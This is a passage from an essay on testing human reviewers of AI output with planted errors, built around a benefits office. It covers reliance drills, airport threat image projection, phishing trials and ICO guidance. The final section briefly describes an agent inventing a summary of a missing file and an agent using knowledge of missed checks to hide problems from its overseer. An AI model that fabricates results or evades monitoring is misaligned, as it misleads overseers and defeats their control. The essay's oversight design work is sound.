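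An average of 75% would leave about half of the clerks below the floor. If their true scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average has to stay above about 80% to keep nine in ten above 75%. The average falls to that level after three months on every curve in the table, so three months is a good first interval, and the office doesn't have to predict later scores to choose it. If three clerks at a time spend a week on the manual team, all forty will have a turn in just over 13 weeks.

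The office should measure important skills separately, because a single overall score could hide the loss of one of them. Macnamara and colleagues cite research showing that cognitive skills fade faster than practised physical ones. A clerk might still read payslips accurately after a year but forget the rule on one-off payments within two months.

### What unaided practice costs

Practicing on real cases without the system does harm if the system would have done better. Suppose clerks get 98% of decisions right with the system and 90% without it. If they decide 500 of 10,000 real claims by hand for practice, they will make about 40 extra mistakes. In another 300 claims, suppose the system is down or its draft is wrong, so the result depends on the clerk's own skill. If practice keeps clerks at 90% on those claims instead of 70%, it prevents 60 mistakes, more than it causes. If there are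 only 100 such claims, it prevents 20 mistakes and does more harm than good.

If mistakes do equal harm, practice on real cases is worthwhile when:

*u* × *r* > *s* × *g*

Here *u* is the share of cases that depend on the person's own skill, *r* is the accuracy that practice preserves in those cases, *s* is the share of cases used for practice, and *g* is the accuracy lost in the practice cases by working without the system. If mistakes during a failure do more harm than ordinary mistakes, the left side should be multiplied by the ratio of the two harms.

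The Norwegian trial shows how much *g* can vary. With AI, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%. If they did one procedure in ten without AI, they would miss such a polyp in about 8 more patients per 1,000. The missed polyps would not necessarily become cancers, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more small growths with AI reduces cancer deaths. For the experienced doctors, AI brought no measurable gain, so practice without it would probably do their patients little harm.

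Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI mainly to trainees, because they benefit most. But trainees still have to learn to work without it. Their unaided results didn't fall after they used AI, but by then they had about 17 months' more experience, and nobody knows how much they would have improved without AI.

The office can often avoid the trade-off by having clerks practise on cases where a mistake can't hurt anyone. Clerks can re-decide closed claims, including the random sample the office already uses to find missed errors, and experienced staff can settle disagreements. Re-deciding ten claims a month, at fifteen minutes each, takes a clerk two and a half hours. Pilots can practise in simulators, and doctors can review recordings. On live claims, a clerk can decide first and then look at the system's draft, so the claimant still benefits from the system.

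Some skills aren't worth keeping. Macnamara and colleagues accept that people may not need a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at it in nearly all circumstances. People may not need the skill even with a less reliable system, if its failures are obvious and the work can wait. An office can leave new claims for a day while someone repairs the scanner, so forty clerks don't all need to practise typing in payslips. They do need to practise judging income, because nothing signals that a figure in a draft is wrong and the claimant may need the money that week. If an office lets a skill go, it should decide in advance who will stop the work when the system fails, and keep a few people who can still do the work by hand.

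## Testing supervisors with planted errors during real work

A clerk who does well on practice claims may still approve wrong drafts at work, where the queue is long and the last few hundred drafts were fine. The office would be slow to notice this from ordinary work. If only 1 draft in 500 is wrong, a clerk who reviews 2,000 drafts a month sees about four errors, and the office doesn't know which drafts contain them. To find out sooner, the office could put known errors into the clerk's queue and check whether the clerk rejects them.

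### The reliance drill

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a test of this kind. They call people over-reliant if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The drill has five steps:

1. Choose the task and the error. The error shouldn't be obvious, but it has to make the AI's answer worse than the person's own would have been. Where any mistake matters, a small one is enough. Where speed matters too, a quick and slightly wrong answer may still be the better one, so investigators have to decide how bad the error must be. If they can't, they use a range from mild to glaring.
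2. Assess the risk. An unannounced error during real work gives the most realistic result, and a separate test environment is the safest place for one.
3. Run the drill. Investigators discreetly alter the AI's output and record whether the person rejects it. They stop anyone who accepts it.
4. Look for harm, correct it, and debrief the people tested.
5. Deal with any over-reliance. Someone who misses the error hears about it at once, and someone who keeps missing errors takes a course. If many people fail, the organisation changes the way they work or, in the extreme case, withdraws the AI.

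In the paper's main example, an AI assistant drafts doctors' emails to patients. About one email in a thousand is altered to include a small medical mistake, and the system flags any doctor who tries to send it. The system also prevents doctors from sending emails during the drill. Blocking only the altered email would be better, since the others are real.

To plant an error, investigators can alter an output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In a demonstration, Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a convincing false answer to a question about a heart sound, and it named the wrong heart defect. Without that instruction, it typically named the right one. Having a model generate errors in a live queue is risky because nobody checks them before the supervisor sees them. Errors that experts have written and piloted, like the practice items, are safer.

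The drill also doesn't quite measure over-reliance as the paper defines it. A medical student who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not have known the right one, and so wouldn't have done better alone. To distinguish over-reliance from lack of knowledge, the trainer needs the student's results on similar cases without AI. As in training, the office also has to count the correct drafts that a clerk rejects.

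### Objections to the drill

The most serious objection is that someone may act on the planted error. Hunter and colleagues would run a live drill only where investigators are confident they can stop it in time. They rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, and would test military operators only in a training environment.

A drill may also come at a bad moment, such as when a doctor turns from routine questions to an emergency. The paper suggests that a manager secretly choose the time, or that some doctors be able to suspend drills. A doctor in an emergency may well forget to suspend them, so it is safer to exclude urgent work automatically.

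Other objections concern the people tested. They may become anxious because anything on the screen could be a trick, start rejecting good advice, or switch to unmonitored AI tools on the internet. The paper's main answer to the last two problems is the debriefing, which should explain what the AI does well and why outside tools may be unreliable or insecure. For anxiety, it recommends monitoring morale and mental health. These replies are weaker because explanations alone have done little to improve people's judgement of AI output in experiments, and monitoring morale can detect a decline but doesn't prevent one.

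The paper reports no trial but proposes one with at least 150 medical students, who would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and another with it. A third would use AI and also get one or two deliberately wrong suggestions, followed by feedback, on questions that don't count towards the score. An optional fourth group would get the wrong suggestions without the feedback. That group would be worth including, because without it the trial couldn't show whether any benefit came from the feedback or just from encountering an error. A one-hour trial also can't show what happens after a year of drills. The closest experience with that comes from airports and company email.

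### Threat images in real bags

Airport security officers look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. In threat image projection, software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It then displays a message telling the officer that the threat was artificial if they reported it, or that they missed one if they let the bag through. The software records each officer's results.

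Two features are worth copying. The bag contains no weapon, so there is nothing to undo if the officer misses the image. Officers also can't tell a projected gun from a real one until the message appears, so they have to treat every threat as real.

It is less clear how well the records measure one person's performance. Hofer and Schwaninger published a study on using them this way in 2005, and Buser and colleagues were still examining their reliability and validity in 2025. One difficulty is that some threats are much harder to see than others, so an officer who happens to get the hard ones looks worse than a colleague who doesn't.

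### Missing what is rare

The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, also occurs in airport screening. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did.

In later experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a higher threshold for reporting a target rather than a poorer ability to distinguish one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short period of frequent targets with feedback after each image worked. People then kept a better threshold through a longer period in which targets were rare and they received no feedback.

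A benefits office could try this without changing the live queue. Clerks might start the day with ten practice drafts, half of them wrong, and see the correct answer after each. This would take half an hour at three minutes a draft. It is uncertain whether it would work, because searching an image for an object is a different task from comparing a letter with a payslip, and some reluctance to flag errors is sensible when they are rare.

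### How often to plant an error

Suppose 1 draft in 500 is wrong, and the office plants an error in 1 of every 100. In 500 drafts, the clerk meets about one real error and five planted ones, so about 1 draft in 83 now contains an error.

These numbers support Bainbridge's concern that artificial failures would make operators stop trusting the system. A clerk who isn't told which errors were planted will conclude that the system fails six times as often as it does. The table estimates the harm from this mistaken belief over 10,000 real drafts, of which 20 are wrong. As with course B's trainees, it assumes that *d′* is 2.17 and that a missed error is 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

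| | Threshold suited to 1 error in 500 | Threshold suited to 1 error in 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors missed | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 86 | 604 |
| Total harm, measured in false alarms | about 435 | about 765 |

The clerk who adjusts to the planted errors misses fewer real ones but rejects seven times as many good drafts. Planting errors makes the work worse overall unless a missed error is more than about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. The office can reduce this risk by telling clerks the system's real error rate and by revealing each planted error as soon as the clerk responds to it.

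The other remedy is to plant errors less often. At Hunter and colleagues' rate of one in a thousand, 1 draft in 333 would contain an error, which is much closer to the real rate. But a clerk would need 20,000 drafts, or ten months' work, to meet 20 planted errors. At 1 in 100, it would take one month. An office could test each clerk at the higher rate for one month a year, without saying which month, and plant nothing in the other eleven. The results would probably overstate how well clerks catch errors during the rest of the year, since the prevalence effect should make them miss more when errors are rare again.

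### What twenty planted errors can show

Even 20 planted errors are too few to measure one person's miss rate precisely. If a clerk's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)^*n*. For *n* = 20, that chance is 5% when *m* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so a clerk with a perfect score could still be missing one error in seven.

| Planted errors | Missed | Plausible miss rate |
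|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Up to 14% (one-sided 95% limit) |
| 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% (95% interval) |
| 59 | 0 | Up to 5% (one-sided 95% limit) |
| 800, across 40 clerks | 80 | 8% to 12% (95% interval) |

The interval in the last row doesn't account for differences between clerks and between errors, so the true interval is somewhat wider. Still, the office learns far more about its clerks as a group than about any one of them. It can also see which types of error they miss most often, and change the screen or the training to address them.

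Rankings of individual clerks would mostly reflect luck. Suppose all forty clerks have the same 10% miss rate. After 20 planted errors each, about five clerks will have a perfect score and about five will have missed four or more. A manager might praise the first group and discipline the second.

A fairer rule is to give anyone who misses four or more planted errors a second month of testing, and to retrain only those who miss four or more again. A clerk with a true miss rate of 10% has about a 13% chance of failing the first month but less than a 2% chance of failing both. A clerk with a true miss rate of 40% has about a 97% chance of failing both.

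### Fake scam emails

Many companies already test their staff during real work by sending simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. An employee who clicks the link learns that it was a test and sees a short lesson. Hunter and colleagues regard reliance drills as a broader version of this practice and think firms could sell them the same way. Large trials of simulated phishing should make buyers of reliance drills cautious.

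Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking a simulated phishing link. The lessons reduced the average failure rate by just 2 percentage points. Employees who had recently completed their annual security course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago.

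The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients, and others more than 30%. A company that sent hard emails in January and easy ones in June could report a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. An office that plants errors of varying difficulty can misread its results in the same way.

Ho and colleagues give two reasons why the lessons did so little. Only about 10% of employees clicked in a typical month, so the rest got no lesson, and those who got one mostly ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish a lesson may already be more careful. Those who completed more of the static lessons did worse.

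Over 56% of employees clicked at least once during the study. If everyone were equally easy to fool, with one person in ten clicking each month, about 57% (1 − 0.9^8) would click at least once in eight months by chance. This comparison is rough because the emails varied so much, but it fits another finding, that avoiding one email was a poor predictor of avoiding the next.

Other trials also found little benefit from training. Ho and colleagues report that in a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, those who got lessons later failed more often than those who got none. In a smaller follow-up, lessons helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing again, so the benefit may have come from the reminder. *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) draws that conclusion from a study of 12,511 people at a US financial technology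 firm. Some earlier studies had found that staff improved over time, but those studies had no untrained group for comparison.

Planted errors might teach more than fake emails. Employees reading email are usually trying to get something else done, whereas checking drafts is the clerk's job, and the clerk has the evidence at hand. But a pop-up that says "You missed an error" would probably work no better than the phishing lessons did. The office could instead ask the clerk to find the mistake in the file before the next draft opens.

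The office should also check whether the test helps clerks catch more errors. It could give half the clerks feedback at once and the other half three months later, with everyone getting the same planted errors in random order. If the two groups miss equally many errors in the third month, the test is only measuring the clerks' performance, and the office shouldn't count it as training.

### The UK regulator's advice

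The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, suggests a similar test in *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI. It proposes "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO lists these exercises among the options to consider, not among the ways to meet its expectations, so an organisation can leave them out.

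The advice is also hard to interpret. Providing the misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI" could be a test of whether reviewers can be talked out of a correct objection, or the phrase could be a clumsy way of saying that the exercise checks whether they object when they should. The advice includes no rate, method or safeguards.

According to the ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023), organisations should analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it, the law may treat the decisions as solely automated, which brings further restrictions. A clerk who approves 99% of drafts may be careless or may have a good system, and planted errors are one of the few ways to find out which.

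According to the ICO's draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making requires reviewers to have the authority to change a decision, suitable training, and a chance to act before the decision takes effect. These criteria apply every time, so ad hoc spot checks of a few decisions aren't sufficient. The chapter doesn't mention planted errors, but by this standard an office can't use good scores on them to excuse clerks from reviewing other decisions. The wording may change, because the ICO's introduction to the guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), describes the update as still under consultation.

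### Safeguards for the benefits office

Hunter and colleagues' procedure includes neither a central list of planted errors nor advance consent, and an office needs both. The following rules are a proposal that nobody has tested as a set.

Planted errors should go into invented claims, because a clerk who rightly rejected an altered draft for a real claim would delay somebody's payment. Checking 20 invented drafts a month still takes about an hour, so the software should reveal the test once the clerk has rejected the draft and marked the fault. Otherwise, the clerk might spend another quarter of an hour deciding the claim.

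The office should record every planted error in a register, including what is wrong, which document reveals it, who approved it, whose queue it entered, and when it was removed. The clerk's manager doesn't need access to the register, but the technical staff on duty do, because a clerk may report a planted error as a real fault and somebody may shut the system down. The office should also use the register to keep planted drafts out of its accuracy figures and any data the supplier uses to train the system.

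Planted drafts have to be removed automatically. The software that sends letters and payments should block any claim on the register, so that a planted draft can't take effect even if the clerk approves it and the pop-up fails. Planted drafts that nobody has opened by the end of the day should disappear from the queue, and each evening someone should confirm that that day's planted drafts are all gone. Before the first test, the office should approve a few planted drafts to check that the software blocks them.

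Where a delay could hurt someone, supervisors should take these tests in a simulator or a copy of the system, not during real work. Spending three minutes on an invented claim hardly matters when people are waiting for housing benefit, but a three-minute delay in sending an ambulance could do serious harm.

Clerks should agree to the tests beforehand. They need to know the purpose, the approximate number of planted errors, who will see the results and how long the office will keep them, but not when the errors will appear or what they are. Since employees may find it hard to refuse a manager's request, the office should negotiate the terms with staff representatives and let anyone who objects take the test on practice claims instead.

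A single miss should never lead to punishment. Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They describe it as direct evidence of degraded judgement, which is too strong for one miss. Suppose a quarter of clerks are tired at any given time, and tired clerks miss 40% of errors while alert ones miss 10%. The probability that a clerk who has just missed an error is tired is then:

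(0.25 × 0.40) / (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 57%

That is a good enough reason to offer the clerk a ten-minute break, which does little harm if the clerk wasn't tired, but not to send anyone on a course.

### Surveillance and tests people learn to spot

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. If bonuses depended on catching planted errors, clerks would have a reason to look for signs of planting, such as a claimant who doesn't appear in the payments database. They could then catch every planted error but still miss the real ones.

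Both problems would be smaller if only the clerk and a trainer saw individual results, and managers saw only office totals. The office should also plant some invented claims with correct drafts, so that a clerk who recognises an invented claim still has to read the file to find out whether the draft is wrong. Several people should write the errors, and each item should be used only for a short time because colleagues talk.

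The random sample of re-decided claims can help show whether the planted errors are a fair test. If clerks catch 90% of planted errors but, judging by the sample, miss half of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot or too easy to recognise as planted. This check is slow. If 1 draft in 500 is wrong and clerks catch half of those, re-deciding 400 approved drafts a month would find only about five missed errors a year. In the meantime, the trainer can compare the kinds of error found in the sample with those in the register, and plant more of any kind the register lacks.

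### Planting errors in an agent's work

Errors are harder to plant safely in an agent's work because one wrong step affects the next. A planted request for permission should therefore be for a harmless command, such as deleting a folder that exists only for the test. In a report, the tester can change one figure after the agent has finished, then hold the report back until the supervisor has responded.

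Mitchell and colleagues also describe canaries for the agent itself, such as asking it to summarise a file that somebody has deliberately deleted. The agent should reply that it can't find the file. If it invents a summary, the tester could leave the summary in place for a few minutes to see whether the supervisor notices. This error is more realistic than anything a trainer would write, but nobody can schedule it, because the agent may reply correctly.

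The agent must not be able to read the register or the results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could keep problems where the overseer is unlikely to look. The agent could identify those places from a record of every planted error the supervisor missed.
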